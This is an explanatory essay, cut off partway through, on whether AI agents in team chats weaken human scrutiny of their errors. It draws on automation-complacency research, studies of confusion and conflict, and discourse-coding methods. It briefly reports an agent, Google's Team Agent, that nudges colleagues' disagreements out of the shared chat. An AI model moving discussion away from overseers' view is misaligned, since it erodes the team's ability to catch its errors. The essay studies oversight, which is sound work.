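# Does smoother human-AI teamwork weaken the scrutiny that catches AI errors?

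## The question and the background it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work with some independence, not only when someone asks it a question. In the first few years of chatbots and coding assistants, most people used them alone. By 2026, companies were selling agents that work inside a team's chat and documents, where several colleagues share one agent and build on its output. This is a mixed team, meaning at least one person and at least one AI agent working on a shared task. The people in it still have to notice when the agent gets something wrong. One worry is that they will notice less as the work gets smoother, because confusion and disagreement often make people stop and check.

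Suppose two analysts at a retailer need to merge two customer lists before a mailing. One list has 6,200 rows, the other has 4,100, and some customers appear on both. The analysts give the job to an AI agent, which treats any rows with the same name as duplicates and keeps only one of them. The merged file has 8,900 rows, a believable total for two overlapping lists, and it opens normally with its columns aligned. But 300 of the 1,400 deleted rows belonged to different people who shared a name with another customer. Nobody asks how the agent matched the rows, and the mailing goes out without those people.

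This is a silent error, one that causes no visible failure and passes the routine checks. If the analysts had merged the lists by hand, one of them would probably have noticed two David Smiths at different addresses and asked the other whether they were the same customer. They could still have made the same error, since people also delete duplicates by name in spreadsheets.

### The argument and its rival

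The worry can be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. An AI agent on the team lowers confusion and disagreement.
2. Confusion and disagreement prompt people to ask questions and to challenge claims.
3. Questions and challenges catch errors.
4. Questions and challenges also build the understanding that people need to catch later errors.

If all four hold, smoother teamwork lets more errors through.

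Confusion here means the feeling of meeting something that does not fit what one believes or expects, such as the second David Smith. A challenge is a turn in conversation that disputes a claim, offers a counterexample or demands evidence. When the analysts merge the lists by hand, their confusion over David Smith leads to a question that keeps 300 customers from being lost. Both analysts also learn that names do not uniquely identify people in these data, which they can use next month when a different file arrives. Using the agent saves them an afternoon, but they learn nothing about the data.

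Each premise describes a tendency, and any of them could fail to hold. An agent might clear up trivial confusion but leave the kind that leads to useful questions. People can examine a claim silently, so a quiet team may still be paying attention. A team can also ask many questions about the wrong things.

The conclusion also hides an ambiguity. How many errors get through depends on how many the team makes as well as on the share it catches. Imagine a team that makes 40 errors on a project and catches 30, so that 10 get through. With an agent it makes 12 and catches 6, so that 6 get through. The catch rate has dropped from 75% to 50% and the client is still better off. Strictly, then, the premises support a claim about scrutiny, the active examination of a claim or piece of work for error, whether spoken or silent. Whether more errors reach the client in total depends on how good the agent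 is, and the premises leave that open. (A lower catch rate could still matter a great deal to the second team, if the six errors that slip past are the expensive ones.)

On the rival reading, a quiet team is a good sign, because people who coordinate well have less to ask about. If the agent sorts out the column names and date formats, the analysts can focus on the more important problem of how to tell one customer from another. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described something similar in industrial plants. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with the fewest possible actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target, so making few corrections there is a sign of skill. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, point out that when people supervise coding agents, checking every action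 becomes unnecessary and burdensome as the agents grow more capable.

Both readings predict fewer questions, but they predict different outcomes when there is an error to catch. A team that asks little because it coordinates well should still stop at the 300 missing customers, whereas one that is quiet because nothing bothered anyone will send the mailing. Counting questions therefore cannot show which reading is right unless we also know what errors were there to catch.

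### What an agent does in a team at the end of 2026

Qadri, Denton and colleagues at Google (2026) describe one such agent in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*. More than 20 teams at the company adopted the agent, called "Team Agent", in their daily work over five months. It has its own account, and a team can give it the same access to chats, documents and code that a human colleague would get. People call on it by tagging it in a chat. Without being prompted, it also files bug reports based on a discussion, schedules a meeting when the chat suggests one is needed, turns a brainstorm into a project document, and flags new work that departs from earlier design decisions.

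Much of this cuts waiting and clerical effort, but some of it deals directly with disagreement, which is a different kind of friction. The developers built Team Agent to nudge derailing conversations out of the group chat. One participant told the researchers that it also offered to set up meetings between colleagues who were merely airing different points of view and were "doing fine discussing right here in the chat". That is one person's recollection, so it is little evidence of how often agents do this. It does mean that less disagreement can be a design goal as well as a side effect of faster work.

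Qadri and colleagues list Claude Tag, Grok Bot and Slackbot as commercial products of the same general kind. Anthropic launched Claude Tag in June 2026 for the workplace chat program Slack. The headline of Fortune's launch report, *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* (2026), gives the gist of the sales pitch. According to Engadget's *Anthropic partnered with Slack to add Claude as your new teammate*, everyone in a channel shares a single Claude, can see what it is working on, and can pick up a conversation where somebody else left off.

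*How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) gives several examples of work that people at the company hand over to it. In one, a salesperson had asked for a document explaining a new feature to customers, and the request had grown into a thread of more than 15 messages, with some tension over what was needed. Instead of clarifying the request, a marketer asked Claude to produce the document from the thread, and a two-page draft arrived in about two minutes. She then spent most of 45 minutes scrutinizing it. She asked whether everything in the draft was correct, supplied official sources, noticed that a truncated copy of the thread had skewed the framing, and went through four versions. The quick handoff looks like what the four-premise argument describes, but on this account the time saved went into checking, which fits the rival reading.

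Another of Todorova's cases resembles the customer lists. An employee wanted the names of all the colleagues who had requested a feature on behalf of a customer. Claude ran some 20 searches, added a list from another internal assistant, removed the duplicates and returned about 24 accounts in 26 minutes. Todorova does not say how Claude decided which entries were duplicates. The same employee later had Claude condense roughly 120 raw findings into a report of 37 product problems. Claude found 15 more only after the employee asked it to check its work. Because Anthropic sells the product and picked the examples, they are a poor guide to how often people check Claude's work, though they give a fair idea of what people delegate.

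### What human oversight is for

People oversee an agent to make sure that its work is what they wanted, and to step in when it is not. Dissanayake and colleagues define effective oversight as recognising when work needs closer evaluation and re-engaging at the right moment. Under this definition, people need not be constantly vigilant, but they must do more than take part. Someone can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that call for human judgement. The two analysts, for example, gave the instruction, opened the file and looked at the total, but did not look at the deleted rows.

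The difficult part of the definition is recognising when closer evaluation is needed. A crash or a failed test makes the need obvious, but a silent error gives no such cue, so the team has to find its own reason to look. In the four-premise argument, those reasons come from confusion and disagreement. If an agent removes them and its errors are silent, it is hard to see what would prompt the closer evaluation.

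### Automation complacency and the ironies of automation

Researchers studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before there were AI agents to supervise. They use the term automation complacency for reduced monitoring of machines that have proved reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, ties complacency to workload: it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. The term's suggestion of laziness is therefore a little unfair, since an analyst who has seen twenty good merges has sensible grounds for turning to something else during the twenty-first. Smooth work may well free attention, but that attention can easily go to the next task, and the rival reading depends on some of it returning to the agent's work.

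Bainbridge's paper is the classic statement of a wider problem. She argues that designers automate a process partly because they see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, but then leave that operator the tasks they could not automate. The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge reports that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The irony she considers more serious is that the company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. The operator cannot retrace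 every decision in real time and can only check, at some general level, whether the results seem acceptable, a test the merged customer list would pass.

Taking over is harder still. Manual skill fades without use, and operators develop knowledge of how a process behaves only by using that knowledge and getting feedback. They also need a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that picture and must act on very little information when something goes wrong. Bainbridge also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had built up by hand, which the next generation could not be expected to have. The fourth premise of the argument, about understanding and later errors, is closely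 related to this.

Bainbridge also warned about silent errors. An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, so operators see no trend until it is beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

It is unclear how far Bainbridge's ironies apply to the analysts, who were working with a customer list and had all afternoon, whereas the operator of a chemical reactor may have seconds. But the review *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found the ironies intact despite faster and more reliable technology. According to a set of lecture slides on a NASA website, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. Dissanayake and colleagues also connect Bainbridge's work to present-day AI agents. Her paper has little about conversation, though. She wrote mainly about an operator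 facing a panel, while the four-premise argument is largely about what colleagues say or don't say to one another.

### Why collaborative learning research applies

Collaborative learning research studies what happens when people learn, or try to learn, something together. Dillenbourg (1999), in *What do you mean by 'collaborative learning'?*, gives roughly this as the broadest definition and finds it unsatisfactory. In much of the field, the activity is joint problem solving with learning as a side effect, much as in an office. Dillenbourg's central point is that peers learn because working together sets off extra activities that trigger learning, such as explaining and disagreeing, and not simply because there are two of them. He adds that nothing guarantees these activities will occur. The second and fourth premises similarly rely on disagreement, so his caution applies to them too. Two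 analysts and an agent can share a channel without any explaining or disagreement.

Dillenbourg, Baker and colleagues (1996), in *The evolution of research on collaborative learning*, describe how the field also shifted from studying how individuals function in a group to studying the group itself. Taking the group as the unit of analysis suits the present question, since the bad merge got past a team and either analyst could have stopped it.

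These researchers have spent decades studying groups that agree too early. Mercer, Wegerif and Dawes (1999), in *Children's Talk and the Development of Reasoning in the Classroom*, draw on observations in 12 British primary schools, where children who cooperated tended to pool information uncritically. They call this cumulative talk and contrast it with exploratory talk, in which partners challenge one another, giving reasons and offering alternatives. Cumulative talk is pleasant and cooperative, so a visitor to the classroom might well take it for good teamwork.

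In *Scripting Argumentative Knowledge Construction in Computer-Supported Learning Environments*, Weinberger, Stegmann and colleagues describe a similar pattern among university students. In quick consensus building, learners only appear to accept a partner's contribution so that the discussion can move on. They can instead reach agreement through conflict, by picking out a specific point in what the partner said and changing it or proposing something else. The two differ in transactivity, the degree to which people build on, test or dispute one another's reasoning. If one analyst says "looks good, let's send it" and the other says "fine", they have reached quick consensus. A transactive reply would be "These two have different postcodes, so the name can't be enough", which would have prevented the error in the list.

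The methods transfer to human-AI teams because researchers use them to study talk, which can be recorded, categorised and counted. When a mixed team works in a chat channel, the record includes the agent's messages. Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) note in *Read the Room or Lead the Room* that computers in this field have mostly been the platform on which people collaborate, whereas an AI agent can contribute to the discussion as a teammate. They therefore analyse the agent's messages alongside those of the humans.

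Education research needs to be applied to this case with care, because researchers usually want to know what each student learned, while a retailer wants a correct list. Dillenbourg warned against generalising from pairs who work together for an hour to groups of forty who work together for a year, and an office team with a permanent agent is quite different from both. He also observed that partners need only enough mutual understanding to continue with the task at hand. The two analysts understood each other and the agent well enough to get the mailing out, but not well enough to know that 300 people were missing from it.

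## What friction and confusion do for a team

The argument's second premise is that confusion and disagreement prompt people to ask questions and challenge claims. How far this is true depends on the kind of friction a team has. Friction is anything that slows or interrupts joint work, and a lot of it only irritates people.

### Kinds of friction

Procedural friction comes from tools and waiting, such as a file that won't open or a colleague who takes a day to send the second customer list. Epistemic friction comes from conflicting beliefs or evidence, as when one analyst thinks two David Smiths are the same customer and the other has noticed that their addresses differ. Personal conflict is about the people themselves, including their manners, values and standing in the team. A rough way to tell the three apart is by what would end them. Procedural friction ends when the file arrives, and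 a good enough reason should end epistemic friction, but personal conflict can continue however much evidence the team has about the customers.

*Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (Nath, Graff and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic friction between people more precisely. A frictive state arises when one teammate believes a claim that bears on the task and another sees evidence against it. Many of these contradictions are harmless, as when the analysts disagree about which shop the longer list came from but still merge it correctly. The paper calls a state functionally frictive only if it blocks or seriously endangers the task until someone resolves it. A disagreement about whether a name identifies a customer would qualify, since 300 people's mail depends on it. Because a frictive state is defined by what people believe, they may be unaware of it. The analysts could hold opposite views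 about names all afternoon without the subject coming up.

The distinction is harder to apply in some ordinary cases. Suppose the retailer requires a manager's approval for every mailing, and approval takes two days. The wait is procedural friction and gives nobody a reason to doubt the merge. But if the approval form has a box for the matching rule, the analyst has to find out what the rule was and may notice a problem with it. The company could keep the box and remove the wait, which doesn't help anyone catch errors.

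A colleague who asks "why?" may not hold a contrary belief, in which case there is strictly no frictive state, although the answer may reveal one. Nath and colleagues still count a remark that contradicts nobody as a friction intervention if it slows the conversation and gets people to re-examine the evidence. The same question can also start a personal conflict. de Wit (2013), in *The paradox of intragroup conflict*, notes that people may take a challenge to their view as a low opinion of their competence. Whether "why?" is epistemic or personal therefore depends partly on who hears it, and a reader can't always tell which it was from a transcript.

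Conflict over status can still include a sound objection. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, by Yuan, Yin and Sun, defines status conflict as conflict over members' relative standing within the team, but people seldom argue about status openly. A senior analyst may insist on matching records by name because the idea was hers, and a junior analyst may object, mainly to win the argument, that one name has two addresses. The junior analyst is still right about the data. If the addresses change the senior analyst's mind, the friction was at least partly epistemic; if she promptly finds another reason to keep her method, it probably wasn't. However, people competing for influence may also share less information, as Yuan and colleagues point out, which makes errors harder to find.

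### From mismatch to inquiry

Unlike all of these, confusion is a feeling within one person. D'Mello and Graesser (2014), in *Confusion*, tentatively class it as an emotion about knowledge. In their account, it unfolds in several steps and can stop at any of them.

Confusion starts with a mismatch large enough to notice, though one that is too large simply bewilders the person. Between these extremes, an analyst who sees David Smith at two addresses reaches an impasse, because she can no longer work out what to do from her current picture of the data. Her attention shifts to the discrepancy. The confusion fades without effect if she looks away within moments, but if she stays with it, she begins to look for the source, perhaps by checking dates of birth or asking her colleague.

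If that inquiry succeeds, she corrects her understanding and goes back to work. If it keeps failing, she becomes frustrated, and if the frustration lasts, she gets bored and gives up. D'Mello and Graesser support this part of the account with recordings of people using AutoTutor, a conversational tutoring program. Learners moved back and forth between engagement and confusion, between confusion and frustration, and between frustration and boredom. Lehman (2014), in *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, uses the term "hopeless confusion" for confusion that a learner cannot resolve.

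D'Mello and Graesser suggest that there is a zone of optimal confusion, in which the mismatch is big enough to notice but not overwhelming, and the confusion lasts long enough to start an inquiry but not long enough to frustrate. They did not measure these thresholds or durations, which they expect to vary with the person and the task, so their model cannot predict whether a given oddity in a file will bother a given analyst. But it explains why silent errors are such a problem for the second premise. The merged list's total of 8,900 rows contradicted nothing that anyone believed, so it never reached the threshold for being noticed.

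The step from confusion to inquiry is less certain than the others. D'Mello and Graesser concede that it is "only an assumption" that people deal with confusion by working on its cause. People can also avoid difficult tasks, ask for help at the first sign of trouble, or attribute the discrepancy to something innocent. For example, an analyst who found the total a bit low might decide that the old lists had always been full of duplicates. When Lehman asked 105 undergraduates what would help them most when confused, they rated more information highest, at an average of 5.15 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.82 for being told the correct answer and 3.64 for taking a break. An AI agent can supply both information and answers in seconds, but this will sometimes end the confusion without resolving its cause. This may matter for the fourth premise, about understanding. D'Mello and Graesser cite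 an analysis of human physics tutoring in which students rarely learned a concept unless they had reached an impasse, regardless of what the tutor explained.

Confused people also tend to keep quiet about it. Among 1,167 responses that learners typed or spoke to AutoTutor, D'Mello and Graesser found only one that amounted to "I'm confused", although video of the same sessions showed numerous emotional episodes. Confused learners did use fewer connecting words such as "because". In a team's chat channel, a confused colleague might just seem terse, and nobody would know they had a question.

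### When two advisers contradict each other

The best evidence that confusion can help comes from three experiments on contradiction, reported partly in *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014) by D'Mello, Lehman and two colleagues. Each learner discussed short descriptions of scientific studies, many of them flawed, with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. In one of Lehman's examples, the study was about a miraculous diet pill, and the question was whether the researchers had used a suitable control group.

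The researchers varied what the two characters said. In the control condition, both gave the correct opinion. In the others, only the tutor was right, only the student was right, or they agreed on something false. The program then asked the learner for an opinion, and it corrected every falsehood before the end. To detect confusion, the researchers collected self-reports, had learners review video of their own faces, and looked at how well they answered questions immediately after the contradiction. The answers were the most revealing measure because learners were reluctant to admit confusion.

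The contradictions did confuse people. Learners who were not confused gained no more than they did in the control condition, while those who were confused gained substantially more. The advantage extended to harder tests in which learners had to find flaws in studies quite unlike the ones they had discussed. D'Mello and Graesser also describe a related experiment in which the program told learners that their correct answers were wrong. These learners took longer to give their next response and spent more time on an explanatory text, but they learned more only if they reported being confused.

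Finding flaws in an unfamiliar study is closer to checking an agent's work than most school tests are, so these results deserve some weight, but they don't show that confusion caused the gains. The researchers could control who met a contradiction, but not who was confused by it. A learner who was paying more attention to one case would be more likely both to notice the contradiction and to learn from the discussion. The setting was also unusually helpful, because somebody voiced the disagreement aloud, the program required the learner to take a side, and the correct answer was eventually revealed. Even so, Lehman reports that some learners never resolved their confusion.

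Offices rarely provide all of that. The analysts' situation was closest to the condition in which both characters agreed on something false, because the agent treated a shared name as proof of a duplicate and neither analyst disagreed. Learners in that condition had only their own knowledge to check the characters' claim against, but the program at least prompted them to give their own view.

### Disagreement in working teams

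Research on office teams has its own names for these kinds of friction. Task conflict is disagreement about the content and outcomes of the work, which is close to epistemic friction. Relationship conflict is disagreement about personalities and values. Process conflict is disagreement about who does what. Despite its name, it has little to do with procedural friction, because faster software won't help when people take an assignment as an insult, as they may if they think the job is beneath them.

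In the 1990s many researchers came to believe that task conflict improves a team's work by making members examine the issues more closely, and management textbooks taught the same. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) tested this idea in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies. Teams with more task conflict tended to perform worse. The correlation was −.23, almost the same as the −.22 for relationship conflict, though task conflict accounted for only about 5% of the variation in performance between teams. Project teams, whose complicated work ought to benefit most from argument, had a correlation of −.26, while in teams doing routine production it was close to zero. De Dreu and Weingart suggest that a little conflict stimulates thought, but that more intense conflict uses up the attention people need for the task.

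Nine years later, de Wit, Greer and Jehn repeated the analysis with 116 studies covering 8,880 groups. The average for task conflict was now −.01, close to zero. Yuan and colleagues have since pooled 268 samples and found a figure between the two earlier averages.

| Meta-analysis | Studies or samples | Task conflict | Relationship conflict | Process conflict | Status conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
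| De Dreu and Weingart | 30 | −.23 | −.22 | not covered | not covered |
| de Wit, with Greer and Jehn | 116 | −.01 | −.16 | −.15 | not covered |
| Yuan and colleagues | 268 | −.09 | −.28 | −.33 | −.38 |

*Average correlation of each kind of conflict with team performance, corrected for measurement error.*

The results for task conflict differ largely because the researchers pooled different studies. More than 80 new studies had appeared since the first meta-analysis, and individual results vary so widely that the average depends on which ones are included. Yuan and colleagues estimate that in 80% of settings the correlation lies between −.48 and .30, a range that includes real harm and real benefit. De Wit and colleagues found more favourable results in top management teams, in studies that measured decision quality or financial results instead of overall performance, and where task conflict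 was not closely tied to relationship conflict. De Dreu and Weingart had already seen signs of this last pattern, with a correlation of −.10 where the two kinds of conflict were loosely related and −.35 where they tended to occur together.

Yuan and colleagues also found worse results for task conflict when team members rated their own performance, and when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time. Results were better in studies that used a newer questionnaire, which better distinguished task conflict from relationship conflict. Some of the harm that older studies attributed to task conflict may therefore have come from relationship conflict.

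These averages are weaker evidence against the second premise than they look. All the studies in De Dreu and Weingart's analysis were correlational, and a team that is doing badly has more to argue about, so poor performance may cause conflict as well as result from it. The usual questionnaire measures how often members disagree about the work, so it doesn't separate a decisive objection from a petty one. Performance is also a broader outcome than catching errors. A team could find every mistake in a customer list and still score badly because arguing made it miss the mailing date. De Dreu and Weingart also point to laboratory experiments in which groups made better decisions when their members started out with different preferences than when they already agreed. The averages do rule out the view that any disagreement about the work is good for a team.

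### Confusion and conflict in nine small groups

Questionnaires about a whole project cannot show whether confusion comes before or after a dispute. Anindho, Venkatesha and colleagues (2026) studied that order in *Ordered Network Analysis of Epistemic Emotions during Collaborative Problem Solving*. They gave nine groups of three people a balance scale and five blocks, told them the weight of one block, and asked each group to agree on the weights of the rest. No AI agent took part. Afterwards, each participant watched the recording alone and reported what they had been feeling, choosing from seven labels that included curious, confused, conflicted and disengaged. The survey tool prompted them if 60 seconds passed without a report.

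The researchers then split the groups into faster and slower halves at the median completion time and used ordered network analysis, which maps which state tends to follow which. Curiosity, optimism and confusion had the strongest links overall. Slower groups moved more often from confused to conflicted, with a link 0.11 stronger than in faster groups. That link's strength was only 0.06 across all nine groups, so it must have been nearly absent from the faster ones. Faster groups moved more often from confused to disengaged, with a link 0.05 stronger than in slower groups. Anindho and colleagues suggest that the faster groups coordinated more smoothly, but also that one or two members may have driven the task while others held back.

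This fits the early steps of the confusion account, in which an unresolved mismatch leads to some kind of struggle. It cannot show that the struggle made anyone more accurate, because all nine groups got the right answer. The slower groups' conflict took extra time without improving their solution. A harder puzzle might or might not have revealed a difference in accuracy.

The differences are also uncertain. Nine groups is a very small sample, and the paper gives no significance test for the contrast between fast and slow. When participants picked two feelings at once, the researchers had to put them in a fixed order, so a few of the recorded moves between feelings are artificial. The label "conflicted" is also ambiguous. It could describe someone at odds with a teammate or someone privately torn between two readings of the scale, and only the first would be apparent to the rest of the group.

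### Which friction prompts scrutiny

A narrower version of the second premise holds up. Friction prompts scrutiny when it shows a specific discrepancy to someone who has the time, the means and some reason to investigate it. Epistemic friction can do this if people state their conflicting beliefs before the argument turns personal. Confusion can do it if the person notices the mismatch and doesn't explain it away. None of the studies above tested whether friction helps a team catch an AI agent's errors, so this is an inference from studies of people learning at screens and of human teams.

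An agent can therefore remove a lot of friction without weakening scrutiny. Waiting for a file doesn't help people question its contents, and a team that argues less about status will probably work better. The agent can also safely clear up confusion that nobody present could resolve, because such confusion tends to end in people giving up. Even epistemic friction can be removed safely when the question has been settled correctly and people can see the answer, though they may learn less than if they had worked it out themselves.

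Google's Team Agent nudges derailing conversations out of the group chat. This reduces noise if the colleagues then meet and settle their disagreement. If they never meet, the frictive state remains, and the people who might have resolved it have stopped talking about it.

Similarly, an agent could merge the customer lists in two minutes and attach the 300 pairs of rows with matching names but different addresses. The analysts would save their afternoon and still see the David Smith rows. The agent in the example was just as fast, but it deleted the rows that would have confused someone.

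## How team talk is turned into measurements

To find out whether people question an agent less than they question a colleague, researchers need a way to count questions and challenges that others can repeat. They usually use discourse coding, which sorts each turn of a conversation into defined categories, called codes. They can then count the turns in each category and compare teams.

### From a transcript to codes

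Researchers first divide the transcript into units. In a chat channel the obvious unit is the message, which *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used. In the study, 92 three-member groups had ten minutes to rank twelve items salvaged from a plane crash by their value for survival. In 64 of the groups, one member was an AI agent posing as a person. The discussions produced 3,160 messages.

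One message can do several things. An analyst who writes "looks good, but how did it match the rows?" has both agreed and asked a question. Yan and colleagues allowed only one code per message from each of three sets, so their coders would have had to choose. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, studied 17,930 turns of one-to-one career conversations between young adults and an AI agent, and let each agent turn have several codes. The agent's turns averaged 2.8 codes, so a one-code rule would have lost well over half of the codes.

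Researchers then write a codebook, in which they define each code, give examples and decide in advance how to handle hard cases. For example, Nepal and colleagues needed a rule for "challenge". If a person voices a worry about a plan and the agent asks to hear more, coders record a follow-up question. They record a challenge only if the agent introduces a doubt that the person had not raised, so they have to check what the person said earlier.

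Two people then code the same turns separately. Yan and colleagues' coders first practised together on 632 messages and refined the definitions. In the main round, they could see the three messages before and after each one but were not told which experimental condition a group was in. This work is slow, and human coders often code only 10% to 25% of a team communication dataset, according to *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025).

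### Agreement beyond chance

If two coders often disagree about what a challenge is, the number of challenges depends on who did the counting. The percentage of turns on which they agree makes them look better than they are, because two people labelling at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

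Suppose two coders read 100 messages and mark the challenges. They both mark the same 15, each marks 5 that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 75. They agree on 90 messages, so observed agreement is .90. Each coder marked 20% of the messages, so by chance both would mark 4% (.20 × .20) and both would leave 64% unmarked (.80 × .80), which makes chance agreement .68. Kappa is then (.90 − .68) ÷ (1 − .68), or about .69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the scale that *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) uses, .4 to .6 is moderate agreement and .6 to .8 is substantial.

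If challenges are rare, the coders might still disagree about ten messages but agree on only one challenge and both leave the other 89 messages unmarked. They have again agreed on 90 out of 100, yet kappa drops to .11, because two people who rarely mark anything will agree on most messages by chance. The same effect appears in *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI companions, where one language model matched the majority label 92.6% of the time on one variable but had a kappa of only .53.

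Nepal and colleagues' human coders agreed least on the code "challenge". Their kappa was .34, although the other reported figures imply that they agreed on 93 of the 100 agent turns they both read. An adjusted kappa, which fixes chance agreement at one half, is .86, mainly because the coders agreed that most turns were not challenges. The unadjusted .34 is therefore more informative for anyone who wants to count challenges.

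Yan and colleagues' coders had far less trouble, with a kappa of .92 for challenges. They counted any open disagreement or alternative proposal as a challenge, and 18% of all messages qualified. Half of the AI agents also had instructions to be blunt and sceptical, and blunt messages, such as one that begins with "Nah", are easy to classify. The career agent, by contrast, challenged people in only 1.2% of its turns, and did so gently. Office colleagues are probably closer to the career agent than to the blunt teammates, so their challenges are likely to be harder to code than those in Yan and colleagues' study.

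That figure may also be slightly too high, because the 3,160 messages appear to include the 632 that the coders had discussed in training, and the two met regularly during the main round to resolve discrepancies. The reported overall kappa of .92 does follow from the paper's table of matches and mismatches for the five social codes, which shows 2,963 identical labels, or 94%, with chance agreement at 22%.

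### Four dimensions and five social modes

Yan and colleagues took their codes from Weinberger and Fischer's (2006) *A Framework to Analyze Argumentative Knowledge Construction in Computer-Supported Collaborative Learning*. It separates four dimensions of a discussion that researchers can measure independently.

Participation covers who contributes and how much. Yan and colleagues counted words and measured evenness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. If the two analysts write 120 and 60 words and the agent writes 180, evenness is .78, which is fairly balanced. This measure doesn't show whether either analyst read what the agent wrote.

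The epistemic dimension describes what people do with the subject matter. They may restate the facts of the case, explain a general principle, apply a principle to the case correctly or incorrectly, or fall back on everyday intuition. A sixth code covers talk unrelated to the content. The coder has to know the right answer to tell correct applications from incorrect ones. A coder who did not know about the 300 missing customers might well accept "same name, so same customer" as sound reasoning in the analysts' chat.

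Argument structure describes how people support their claims. A claim can stand alone or come with a hedge, a reason, or both. "It's a duplicate" is a bare claim, and "it's a duplicate because the name and birthday match" is a grounded one. Questions and coordinating remarks go into a separate category.

The fourth dimension, social modes, is about what people do with one another's contributions, so it bears most directly on questioning. There are five modes:

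- A new idea is a contribution that makes no reference to what anyone else has said.
- A request asks a partner for information, feedback or action.
- Quick consensus is agreement that adds no reason, test or change.
- Integration extends a partner's reasoning or combines it with one's own.
- A conflict-oriented turn disputes a partner's point or proposes a replacement.

In a doctoral dissertation on collaborative learning, Weinberger describes how each mode can affect a group. Stating an idea lets others see any misconception in it. A question can reveal a gap in understanding, although students who get used to asking for help may stop attempting the task. Conflict pushes people to test several views and find better arguments, but people who put staying on good terms first may avoid it and adopt a wrong idea.

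Quick consensus and integration can be hard to tell apart. A colleague who says "right, by postcode as well" may have changed her mind or may just want to move on. In Yan and colleagues' study, coders agreed less on integration than on the other four modes, though agreement was still high at .84. Weinberger also cautions that talk may be a biased indicator of what people are thinking. An analyst who silently checks ten deleted rows and then types "fine" has scrutinised the merge, but coders would record quick consensus.

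### The transactivity index

Yan and colleagues combine the five modes into a single number, the transactivity index. Each new idea scores 1, each request 2, each quick consensus 3, each integration 4 and each challenge 5, and the index is the average score. They calculate it for each person, but the same formula works for a whole conversation.

Suppose that, before sending the mailing, the analysts had discussed the merged file in ten messages. The table gives two versions of that discussion.

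| Social mode | Weight | Example | With questions | Without questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New idea | 1 | "The merged file has 8,900 rows." | 3 | 3 |
| Request | 2 | "How did it match them?" | 3 | 0 |
| Quick consensus | 3 | "Fine." | 1 | 4 |
| Integration | 4 | "Yes, and birthdays would narrow it down further." | 1 | 1 |
| Challenge | 5 | "Two people can have the same name." | 2 | 2 |
| **Transactivity index** | | | **2.6** | **2.9** |

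*Number of messages of each kind in two invented ten-message discussions.*

In the first version, the scores add up to 3 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 10 = 26, for an index of 2.6, close to the average of 2.65 across all 3,160 messages in Yan and colleagues' data. In the second version, the analysts agree at three points instead of asking something. The total becomes 3 + 0 + 12 + 4 + 10 = 29, and the index rises to 2.9. Ten messages containing only the word "fine" would score 3.0, higher than either version.

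The weights follow Weinberger's ranking of the modes from least to most transactive. Agreement ranks above a question, presumably because it at least responds to something a partner said. The order may be defensible as a ranking of how closely people engage with each other's contributions, but it does not rank how well they catch errors. It is slightly awkward even for learning, because Weinberger warns that quick consensus may do harm when it crowds out other ways of reaching agreement. Numbering the modes from 1 to 5 also treats them as equally spaced, although a rank order does not establish how far apart they are.

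A researcher who used this index to monitor oversight could therefore report an improvement even as people stopped asking questions. The index also does not measure whether a challenge is right, so disputing a correct merge scores 5, the same as disputing a faulty one. In Yan and colleagues' data, the index did not predict how accurately people ranked the survival items afterwards.

### A missing term in the argument score

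Yan and colleagues also calculate an argument quality index, which they describe as the proportion of claims that have a reason behind them. The numerator adds claims that are only grounded to claims that are both grounded and hedged. The denominator should contain both of these kinds plus bare claims and claims that are only hedged, but the printed formula leaves out the claims that are only grounded.

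The printed formula must be a mistake, because it leaves grounded claims out of the denominator. The paper counted 401 bare claims, 333 hedged ones, 836 grounded ones and 148 that were both hedged and grounded. The printed formula therefore gives 984 ÷ 882, or 1.12, but a proportion can't exceed 1. Including the grounded claims gives 984 ÷ 1,718, or .57. The printed formula would also have a denominator of zero for a person who gave a reason for every claim and never hedged.

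Yan and colleagues may well have used the right denominator in their software and misstated it only in the paper. In a robustness check, they applied a logit transformation to this index, which only works for values between 0 and 1. The printed formula still needs to be corrected before it is reused.

### Mapping which kinds of talk occur together

Counts and averages discard the order of a conversation. Three questions count the same whether they were answered or ignored. Epistemic network analysis keeps some of this information by recording which codes occur close together.

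The procedure starts with a window that slides through the transcript one message at a time. Yan and colleagues used a window of four messages. For example, one analyst reports the row total (new idea), the other asks how the agent matched the rows (request), the first explains that the agent used names (new idea), and the second objects that two people can share a name (challenge). For each message, the software records which other codes appear earlier in the window, here counting each pair at most once per message. The request follows a new idea, and the second new idea follows the request, so that pair gets a count of 2. The challenge adds 1 to its pair with new ideas and 1 to its pair with requests. Five codes can form ten pairs, and the other seven stay at zero.

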